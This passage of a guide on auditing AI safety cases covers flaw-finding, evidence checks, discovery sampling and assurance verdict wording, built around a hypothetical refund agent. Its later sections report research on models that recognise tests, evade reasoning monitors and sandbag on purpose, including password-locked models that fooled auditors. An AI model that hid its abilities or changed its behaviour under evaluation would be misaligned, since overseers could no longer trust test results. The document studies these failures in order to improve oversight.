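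Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence can tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure they recommend, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how probable the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how probable it would be if *c* were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A score near 1 means strong support, a score near 0 means almost none, and a negative score counts against the claim. The recheck that covered only refunds under £20 would probably find almost no errors however badly the agent handled large refunds, so a reviewer might put the two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.8, for a score of 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.06. For the same result from a representative sample, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, for a score of 0.8. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to invented decimals.

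Their test for accepting a case is that the reviewers have dealt with every identified doubt and that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Residual doubts may stay if people know about them, have examined them and have decided to accept them. For the refund agent, a doubt about whether the error rate is 1% or 1.2% can stay, because the worst case at 1.2% is £6,000. Reviewers must still resolve the doubt about the chat transcripts, because the true rate could be 3%, which would make the worst case £15,000.

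This standard is better than asking for no doubts at all, because it ties the reviewer's effort to the decision. But people can disagree about which doubts are credible, and whoever writes a case benefits if few doubts count. A second problem is harder to fix. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a case falls short if there may be doubts nobody has thought of, which is always possible. They therefore require a comprehensive search for doubts, and reviewers need some way to tell whether a search was comprehensive.

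Reviewers need to record their findings so that others can check them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up a template of 16 items to record about each defeater, including who raised it and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, how it was resolved and what risk remains. They found current practice largely ad hoc, and warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit. They have tried the template on two example systems but have not yet tested it with users.

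### When to stop searching

SCSC's advice on when to stop searching for defeaters is to run a systematic process to completion and apply expert judgement. Practitioners find this hard to follow. Several of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed said the search has no clear stopping rule, unlike older techniques in which engineers work through a list of components and the ways each can fail.

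A reviewer can make a list of that kind from the six tests. The refund case has four steps, one from the three claims to the top claim and one from the evidence to each of the three claims. Six questions about each step make 24 questions, which take an afternoon to work through. Diemert and colleagues mention a real case with about 500 elements. If half of those were steps, the list would have 1,500 questions, which is one reason reviewers check only a sample. A reviewer who finishes the list has asked every question but may still have accepted wrong answers.

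Gao and colleagues suggest treating completeness as a claim that needs its own support. If a safety case states that its authors have found every hazard, it should also show that their method was likely to find them all, that the team was qualified to use it, and that a reasonable further effort found no more. The same three conditions apply to a search for defeaters. Reviewers can stop searching when a further effort finds nothing new, but only if that effort differed from the original one, because a second pass by the same person with the same checklist will have the same gaps.

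Comparing the flaws found by two independent reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many remain unfound. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

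With flaws in place of fish, let one reviewer find *n1* flaws and the other *n2*, with *m* on both lists. The share of the first reviewer's flaws that the second also found, *m*/*n1*, estimates the share of all flaws that the second found, *n2*/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the total:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose two reviewers of a safety case find 12 and 10 flaws, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If only 4 flaws had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, with 18 found and about 12 remaining.

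The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither assumption usually holds, and the most likely failure makes the estimate too low. Suppose the invented case has 10 more flaws that concern fraud, and neither reviewer knows anything about fraud. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the true number is 30. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also lower the estimate, because they increase the overlap and make the search look more thorough than it was. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the software, so that they find few of the same flaws.

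When reviewers have similar backgrounds, it is safest to treat the estimated total number of flaws as a minimum. An estimate well above the number already found is a good reason to keep looking, but one close to that number is a much weaker reason to stop. The estimate also does not measure how serious the missing flaws are.

### How well people find flaws

Few studies have measured how well reviewers check the reasoning in safety cases. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, has the most useful numbers. Two of the researchers independently read three real safety cases, noted every piece of reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on which were fallacies. The cases covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, a Swiss site for storing radioactive waste, and a proposal to manage European airspace as a whole.

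| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different flaws found | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste storage | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(Reviewer A also flagged a third passage in the waste case, which both later judged to be sound.)

The flaws were substantial. In the aircraft separation case, four premises were given for the claim that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three were that various parts of the training had a specification. In the whole-airspace case, the claim that the airspace was safe was based on each region being safe, with no account of what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

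For the whole-airspace case, the capture-recapture formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws, so the reviewers had probably missed about six. For aircraft separation it gives 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5, but that figure is unreliable because the reviewers counted a recurring bad inference differently. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times, while reviewer B marked every instance. If it counts once, the lists shrink to 12 and 4 flaws with one in common, and the estimate falls to 48. That overlap is too small to support any estimate. In the waste case, the reviewers found no flaws in common, so the formula cannot give an estimate.

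One reviewer is probably not enough. In both airspace cases, each of the two reviewers found flaws that the other missed. In the aircraft separation case, each noted two ambiguous passages, but they picked different ones. Greenwell and colleagues attribute part of the difference to reviewer A's greater experience with logic. Their study cannot show what share of flaws a typical reviewer finds, because the true number of flaws was unknown. It also had only two reviewers, both members of the research team, which had chosen cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

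Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how people review safety cases in practice. The practitioners averaged 16 years in the field and were recruited through the researchers' own professional contacts. All 19 had used some form of peer or independent review, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described going through the argument step by step to ask whether the premises support each conclusion, which is the main part of SCSC's fourth step. Some contrasted this with reviews that look mainly at spelling, notation and style. Only two had used numerical confidence methods on a real system.

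One participant's team had already written safety cases for several releases of its product when it first tried arguing from doubts. It found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is a single recollection, and the team might have found some of those problems by taking any fresh look, but it suggests that ordinary review can miss a lot. Extra work was one of the most common obstacles, named by 13 of the 19 participants. One participant worried that the industry trusts peer review too much.

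### Language models as reviewers

Graydon sorted the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in safety arguments into seven types. The most common were using the wrong reasons (16 cases) and ambiguous or misleading language (10). None of the seven types was strictly an error of logical form, which software could have detected decades ago by manipulating symbols. Finding these fallacies requires knowing what the words refer to. Language models can work with meaning, at least in part, so they are more promising reviewers than proof checkers.

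Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases, which covered a car's lane management system, the part of a self-driving system that predicts movement, a drug pump and a messaging server. The models applied each of SCSC's four steps separately, five times with each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

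Most of the reviews that the models wrote from detailed instructions were informative. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the drug pump case gave no support for its claim to have dealt with the danger of an overdose, and it suggested suitable evidence. But the models also made things up, including references to nonexistent parts of an argument. Some failed to list every duplicate label when told to, which a simple program could do perfectly.

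The models also scored each case from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors), and their scores hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the steps and instruction styles. This probably overstates the disagreement, because kappa counts scores of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5, and most average scores lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Readers should still not rely heavily on a single model's score.

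Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the references they invented are weak evidence of what a current model would do. Repeating the study with newer models would not fix its other weakness, the lack of an agreed list of the flaws in the four cases. Without one, the study could measure whether reviews were helpful but not what share of the flaws they caught. Researchers could fix this by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many each reviewer, human or machine, finds. Graydon proposed a similar experiment that would count the errors of logical form that human volunteers miss.

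Models can also write defeaters, but when a model produces hundreds of them, the work shifts to deciding which ones matter. People do not do this consistently. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who judged defeaters written by a language model. The paper proposes a smaller program that scores defeaters automatically. In tests on two cases, an adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider, its scores were more consistent than the experts' judgements. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and where experts disagree about which defeaters are good, there is no settled answer to check the scores against.

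## Checking the evidence

Good reasoning from false facts does not show that a system is safe, so the reviewer also has to check the evidence. SCSC makes this the fifth step of its review, after four steps for checking the reasoning. The reviewer confirms that each item of evidence exists, supports the claim the author attached to it, and is trustworthy. Outsiders can do less of this step than of the earlier ones because most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

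### Reading the files

A safety case can cite a test report that someone planned but never finished, so the reviewer first asks for every item of evidence. The reviewer then compares each item with the claim it is meant to support. In SCSC's example, a safety case claims that engineers have dealt with every entry in the hazard log, their running list of dangers, and the reviewer checks this against the log.

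The retailer's safety case for its refund agent cites a report in which staff rechecked a random sample of 500 refunds and found four wrong, a rate of 0.8%. Suppose the auditor finds that staff skipped 40 of the 500 because the customers' messages were missing. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, an auditor asks whether the conclusion would still hold if every missing item were wrong. It would not, because 44 errors in 500 is 8.8%, which would make the worst month £44,000. The auditor then has to check those refunds some other way, perhaps against the courier's delivery records, and ask why the messages disappeared, because an agent that loses its records whenever a conversation goes badly would matter more than a random computer fault.

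Trust in evidence depends on how people produced it. SCSC compares this to the law, where a court may exclude evidence, or give it less weight, if nobody can vouch for how investigators collected and analysed it. The reviewer counts the mistakes in each item, since every mistake lowers confidence in the rest, and asks whether competent people reviewed it. The reviewer also considers the experience of whoever did any work by hand, and needs some assurance that any tools used work properly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found errors in evidence that Anthropic gave for its risk reports.

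AI developers often use one model to score another model's answers. An auditor can ask how often the scoring model's scores match those of people, or of a scorer built on a different model. The test software also needs protection, because a model running inside the company may have the opportunity to tamper with the code that tests it, as Barrett and colleagues point out in their review of DeepMind's scheming safety case.

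The reviewer also has to look for facts the author left out. It helps to ask for a list of every test run on the system, including those the safety case does not cite.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much checking is enough. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are seriously wrong. Auditors often treat it as a product of three parts:

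audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it.

Suppose the auditor of the refund agent will accept a 5% chance of passing the claim about errors when it is seriously wrong. Refund agents are new, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 1, as if the claim were certain to be wrong without controls. The auditor judges that the retailer's monthly recheck would catch an excessive error rate about half the time, so control risk is 0.5. That leaves:

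detection risk = 5% ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 10%

The auditor therefore needs to do enough work to have a 90% chance of catching the problem. Without the retailer's recheck, control risk would be 1 and the auditor would need a 95% chance.

Auditors may give credit for controls only after testing them. An outside reviewer of a published AI safety case usually cannot test the developer's internal review, so they must leave control risk at 1 and rely entirely on their own work.

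The PCAOB warns that the formula does not include every factor, and its inputs are judgements. Detection risk also concerns only the errors that the company's controls missed, which are likely to be hard to detect. For example, an auditor who reads the same chat transcripts as the staff will probably believe the same lies, so for refunds based on those lies, detection risk is closer to 100% than to 10%, however large the sample.

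### How many refunds to check

Auditors use discovery sampling to work out how many items to check for a given detection risk. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes it as a way to test whether an error rate is below a set limit when auditors expect errors to be rare. For example, an auditor checks a random sample of refunds and, if all of them are correct, concludes that the error rate is probably below the limit.

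If a share *p* of all refunds is wrong, a refund drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor chooses *n* so that a clean sample would be unlikely if the error rate were as high as *p*. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%. Solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean refunds. Even if all 59 are clean, the error rate could still be just under 5%, which could cost almost £25,000 a month against a limit of £10,000. To support the retailer's figure of 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean refunds. The top claim needs only an error rate of 2% or less, which takes 149 clean refunds.

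Confidence is 1 minus detection risk, so the auditor can take the target straight from the audit risk model:

| Detection risk | Clean refunds to support under 5% (£25,000) | Under 2% (£10,000) | Under 1% (£5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 10% | 45 | 114 | 230 |
| 20% | 32 | 80 | 161 |

The last row could apply if the auditor also had another kind of test. The PCAOB's fuller version of the model includes a fourth factor for these tests, such as a comparison of this year's refunds with last year's. If that comparison would miss the problem half the time, the detection risk allowed for the sample doubles from 10% to 20%. The number of refunds in the log hardly affects the sample size needed unless the log is very small, so a sample of 299 would be enough for five thousand refunds or five million.

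A sample that contains errors supports a weaker claim than its raw error rate suggests. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American accounting institute, four errors in a sample of 500 support only the claim that the error rate is at most 1.9%. So even if no messages had gone missing, the retailer's staff could not conclude from four errors that the agent errs less than 1% of the time. At 1.9% the worst month costs £9,500, so the top claim still holds. If overpayments also count as errors, the total is seven, the upper limit is 2.7%, and the worst month costs £13,500.

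Discovery sampling can also reject a good system. An agent that errs on only 0.5% of refunds, half the claimed rate, would make at least one error in 299 random refunds about 78% of the time. After finding a single error, the auditor should usually draw a larger sample before calling the claim false.

### When a clean sample means something

The formula works only if the auditor samples from a defined population, meaning a complete list of the items the conclusion covers. The PCAOB notes that auditors cannot find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, sampling the refund log cannot reveal losses from gift vouchers, which never enter the log.

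The sample also has to be random, so that every refund, ideally from the whole period under audit, has a chance of being included. The auditor needs to see every sample drawn. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 59 refunds will contain no errors about 5% of the time. A retailer that drew ten such samples would have a 39% chance of getting at least one without errors to show the auditor.

The result applies to future refunds only if they resemble past ones, so it no longer holds if the retailer changes the model. Whoever checks the refunds must also be able to recognise a wrong one. The PCAOB calls the risk of such failures nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

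### Why AI evaluations are harder to rely on

Developers support claims about AI models largely with evaluations, in which a model attempts set tasks and the developer scores the results. Evaluations meet few of the conditions for sampling. DeepMind's scheming safety case relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to work out and use facts about itself and its surroundings. Even if those tests were a random sample of all the tasks that need this ability, and a model failed all eleven, the discovery formula would support only the claim that the model succeeds at fewer than 24% of such tasks.

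The tests also overlap. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues put the number of distinct tests at about three, and three failures would support only the claim that the model's success rate is below 63%.

Nobody has a list of all the situations in which a model could do harm, so testers write the tasks they can think of and have time to build. The tests are therefore not a random sample of those situations. Testers also have to use stand-ins for the real danger, because no responsible developer would let a model try to sabotage a working company as a test.

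Larger test suites would help, but they cannot provide the assurance that safety engineers want against the worst accidents. Barrett and colleagues give a failure probability of around one in a billion as typical for systems that could cause severe harm. Discovery sampling would need about three billion failure-free random trials to support that figure at 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues conclude that testing a system only from the outside cannot provide this level of assurance, whether or not the system is AI.

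### Three questions about an evaluation result

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's evaluations on three points, and an auditor can put the same questions to any evaluation result.

Reviewers check whether the test measures the capability. A model can fail the configuration-file tasks because it gives up early or uses the tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Its failure is then partly evidence about its persistence and tool use.

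The auditor checks whether the model reliably performed poorly, since a single failure can come from bad luck or badly worded instructions. The auditor looks for repeated attempts, serious efforts to get the best out of the model (developers call this elicitation), and a fair comparison with people. DeepMind acknowledged that its human comparisons were few and noisy.

The third question is whether the result carries over to deployment. DeepMind's tests mostly gave the model one session on a Linux computer. In real use, a model may build up knowledge over many sessions, or staff may give it information that the test required it to discover. Evidence can be strong on the first two questions and weak on this one, so the reviewers graded it higher for DeepMind's narrow claims about its tests than for its broad claims about deployment.

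The questions also apply to more ordinary systems. Suppose the retailer hires ten people to trick the refund agent, and all ten fail. The auditor would ask whether they used the methods of real fraudsters, how many attempts each made, and whether the agent they attacked had the same instructions as the one customers use.

### How strongly a result supports a claim

A likelihood ratio condenses these questions into one comparison. It takes the two probabilities behind the Kemeny and Oppenheim score, those of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true and if it is false, and divides the first by the second:

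likelihood ratio = P(e | c) ÷ P(e | not c)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the recheck that covered only refunds under £20, these probabilities were roughly 0.9 and 0.8, a ratio of about 1.1. For the same result from a representative sample, they were roughly 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace the logarithm of this ratio to Good and Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War.

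Reviewers can multiply their earlier odds by the ratio to find how far to change their minds, which they can't do directly with the Kemeny and Oppenheim score. A reviewer who thinks the retailer's claim is as likely true as false should move to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, after the representative sample, but only to 53% after the sample of small refunds. A reviewer who began at 9 to 1 against the claim would reach only even odds after the representative sample. Reviewers may end up confident because they started that way, so they should report the strength of the evidence separately from their confidence in the claim.

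Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so treating overlapping tests as independent overstates their combined strength. Eleven tests with a ratio of 3 each would seem to have a combined ratio of 3¹¹, or 177,147, but if they amount to only three distinct tests, the combined ratio is 27. Bloomfield and Rushby show that new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After a hundred successful tests, another success of the same kind is unsurprising, so a different method of analysis would add more.

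They also advise authors to separate what was measured from what it means. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, because the counts came only from aircraft that had survived. Those aircraft had withstood heavy damage to the fuselage, while aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back. In an AI safety case, the measurement may be that a model failed certain tests, and the author has to argue from that result to the claim that the model lacks the ability.

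Barrett and colleagues compared probabilities in this way but kept point estimates out of their main findings because the estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to deployment, which no formula for combining results can settle. The two reviewers who made the comparisons found that doing so made them look at the evidence from different angles, though the outputs were of little direct use.

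### Models that recognise tests

Reviewers can no longer assume that an AI model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, as an engineer can when load-testing a bridge. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

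These scores show what models can do when asked. To know whether a test result is distorted, an auditor needs to distinguish between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does. The three can change in different directions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, against 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate at which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). An auditor who read only the model's own remarks would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

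A model that recognizes a test can bias the result. It may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. If suspicion caused the difference, a model that suspected half its tests would have an unsafe rate of about 32% in testing when its rate in ordinary use was 39%.

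The cause is uncertain, however, because the most blatantly dangerous tasks may be easier both to spot as tests and to refuse. In one run, the model's reasoning included statements that the scene was simulated and that refusing might be correct, but the model went ahead anyway.

The problem has already reduced what outside testers can conclude. In September 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that mentions of being tested were much more frequent in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As a result, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, put less weight on its own tests.

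Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to, and called for auditing methods beyond reading the reasoning. It saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

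### Models that underperform on purpose

Tests of dangerous abilities face a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A developer might also cause it by accident, for example by training a model to suppress a dangerous skill without removing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would notice sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless their instructions contained a password. A blue team then had to work out which models were underperforming.

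The blue team spent 160 hours studying transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models as underperformers and missed one of the two real underperformers. The red team had defeated the transcript checks by training models to imitate a weaker model's answers, and had given the models odd habits, such as double negatives, that made honest ones look suspicious. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average.

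The second phase still produced the most useful result. Training a model on a single correct answer to the test task restored both underperformers to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it did not reliably identify the underperformers. But an auditor who wants to measure what a model can do can use the score after training, without proving that the model had been hiding its ability.

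Training on correct answers to other tasks did not work, so someone has to write a good answer to the dangerous task itself. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with a built-in password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform strategically, and that their small study gives no statistical guarantees.

Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, can weaken test evidence even when it is improbable. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a capable model fails it 5% of the time. A failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the claim that the model lacks the ability. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose. Capable models then fail 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 4. Because a model that fails one test on purpose can fail them all,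 the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, however many tests the developer runs. To raise that limit, the developer needs evidence that deliberate failure is less likely.

### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor can ask the developer for the following, none of which is enough alone:

| Request | What it helps to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model recognises each test when asked | Results that recognition may have distorted | Does not show whether the model acts on it |
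| How often the model mentions testing, in tests and in real use | Contrived tests | Misses recognition that the model does not mention |
| Scores before and after training on a correct answer | Hidden ability | Needs a correct answer to the dangerous task |
| Repeat tests with the model's internal signals of recognition suppressed | Behaviour that depends on recognition | Needs access to the model's internals |

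Li and colleagues recommend that developers report the recognition scores beside the results in safety cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use, and reports that the model mentioned testing about as often in most of the tests as in ordinary traffic. The exception was the jailbreak tests, in which testers try to persuade the model to break its rules. Beam's developers had expected this, and think that spotting such attempts may help the model resist them.

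Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested comes closest to a direct experiment. Researchers have altered the internal signals that track whether a model is in a test, and this changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. If behaviour stays the same when these signals are suppressed, the auditor has some reason to think the original result did not depend on recognition.

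The recognition measurements need auditing too. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model to write the "real use" transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models ranked highest. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the developer measured. The auditor should therefore ask for the questions, the source of the transcripts and the definition along with the score. If the developer provides none of these, the auditor can still accept that the model did poorly on the tests, but has little basis for concluding that it lacks the ability.

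## How auditors word their verdicts

After checking the reasoning and the evidence, an auditor has to tell readers how far they can rely on the result. Most readers will see only the verdict, and "we found no serious problems" could follow three days of reading or a year of testing. Accountants handle this with a small set of graded verdicts. Each has standard wording and requires a certain amount of work, so a trained reader can tell from the wording roughly what the auditor did.

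### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for accountants, defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the auditor passes a seriously wrong claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." The phrase "in all material respects" excludes errors too small to affect a reader's decision. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has not complied.

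Reasonable assurance is still not certainty. Auditors test samples, use their judgement, and often work from evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive.

For limited assurance, the auditor checks fewer items and relies more on questioning staff and looking for odd patterns in totals. The auditor may do little or no testing of the company's controls and seek little outside evidence. If a figure looks strange, a sensible explanation from staff may be enough. For the refund agent, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask an engineer how the £100 cap works, while one giving reasonable assurance would have to do more than ask, for example by attempting a £101 refund.

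Even at the lower level, an auditor who finds a reason to think the claim may be materially wrong has to keep investigating until they can confirm the problem or rule it out.

Limited assurance ranges from work that raises readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance. Two verdicts with identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so IAASB requires the report to summarise what the auditor did and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been. IAASB also notes that if a wrong verdict would do readers great harm, reasonable assurance may be the only level that is meaningful to them. Outside reviews of the most capable AI models often have stakes that high, but only enough time and access for limited assurance.

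An accounting firm that audited an AI safety case would also need to hire specialists. The firm has to assess their competence and objectivity, and it keeps sole responsibility for the verdict. IAASB (2026) made narrow amendments to the standard on using outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Two verdicts on the refund agent

Because the retailer's top claim concerns the future, an auditor would do better to give an opinion on how well the safety case supports it. Accountants treat financial forecasts similarly: in IAASB's model wording, the auditor's opinion is that a forecast is "properly prepared", which does not promise that it will come true. A verdict with reasonable assurance might read:

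> In our opinion, the safety case of 1 October properly supports, in all material respects, the claim that the refund agent will not wrongly pay out more than £10,000 in a month. In a copy of the payment software, we tried to exceed the limits of £100 per refund and 5,000 refunds per month, and the software rejected both attempts. We confirmed that the agent has no other way to pay out money. We drew 299 refunds at random from the year's bank records, checked each against the courier's records and found none wrong. This opinion lapses if the retailer changes the model, its instructions or either limit.

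A verdict with limited assurance on the same safety case might read:

> We read the safety case of 1 October, interviewed the engineers and compared monthly refund totals with last year's. We checked 32 randomly chosen refunds against the courier's records and found none wrong. We did not test the payment software. This work was less extensive than reasonable assurance requires and gives substantially lower assurance. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the safety case fails, in any material respect, to support the claim that the agent will not wrongly pay out more than £10,000 in a month.

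A reader can infer from the reasonable-assurance verdict that someone independent tried to break both limits and would probably have noticed an excessive error rate. If the agent actually erred on 3% of refunds, the worst month would cost £15,000, and a random sample of 299 refunds would contain no errors only about once in 9,000 attempts. Most of the remaining doubt is about things outside the sample, such as whether the courier's records are accurate and whether next year's customers will behave like this year's.

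The limited-assurance verdict supports much less. At the same 3% error rate, 32 random refunds would all be correct about 38% of the time, so the auditor would often issue this verdict on an agent that could break the limit. A reader who initially thought error rates of 0.5% and 3% were equally likely should be only about 69% confident in the lower rate after the 32 clean refunds. The reader also cannot infer that the cap works, because the auditor only asked about it. The verdict could have been worded the same way if the auditor had checked ten refunds instead of 32, so the reader learns more from the summary of the work than from the verdict.

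An auditor can also give a separate verdict on each part of a claim, with its own level of assurance. The retailer might get reasonable assurance on the cap and limited assurance on the error rate. The top claim would then deserve no more than limited assurance, because the argument for it depends on the error rate.

### Whether readers notice the difference

*Managing Expectations* (2025) measured how much confidence people had in a company's sustainability information at different levels of assurance. The participants were experienced auditors and MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. The students distinguished limited from reasonable assurance, but there were significant gaps between their confidence and the auditors' because the students did not adjust enough for the lower level.

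An explicit comparison between the two levels of assurance seems to be much of what helps readers tell them apart. Accounting rules require it only in limited-assurance reports. In one experiment, readers could not distinguish the levels when neither kind of report contained the comparison. When only the limited-assurance reports contained it, only readers who knew something about assurance could. When both kinds contained it, the less informed readers could too. Layout can also matter. In another experiment, with 436 American investors, the level of assurance on sustainability information affected their judgements only when that verdict appeared separately from the verdict on the company's accounts.

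These experiments were about company reports, and people may read a verdict on an AI model differently. But many of those readers will know less about auditing than an MBA student. A reviewer who gives an AI model limited assurance should expect some readers to trust the verdict too much. Every verdict should explain what the other level of assurance would have involved.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed

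Auditors withhold a clean verdict when the claim is materially wrong or when they could not get enough evidence to judge it. They then choose a verdict based on whether the problem is pervasive, meaning that it affects all or a large part of the claim.

| Problem | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is materially wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

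In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. If the £100 cap did not apply to the few refunds the agent pays in foreign currencies, the auditor could accept the safety case except for those refunds. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects the claim, for example because the error rate turned out to be 5% and the worst month £25,000. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any conclusion. If the retailer refused to release the customers' messages and delivery records, the auditor could not tell whether the agent owed anyone a refund, and would have to disclaim.

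A disclaimer looks milder than an adverse conclusion, so a company could be tempted to withhold evidence of a fault. The IAASB limits this tactic by requiring an auditor who lacks evidence but knows of a material error to describe both problems. The company can still benefit if the auditor withdraws, which the IAASB allows where the law permits, because readers may then never see a report.

IAASB also requires auditors to keep their recommendations and side remarks separate from the verdict. An auditor who wants to stress a fact that the company has already disclosed, such as the retailer's plan to change models in the spring, does so under a separate heading and states that the verdict is unchanged. AI reviewers have no agreed set of verdicts like this, although METR uses its own rating scale for Anthropic's risk reports.

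### Findings without an opinion

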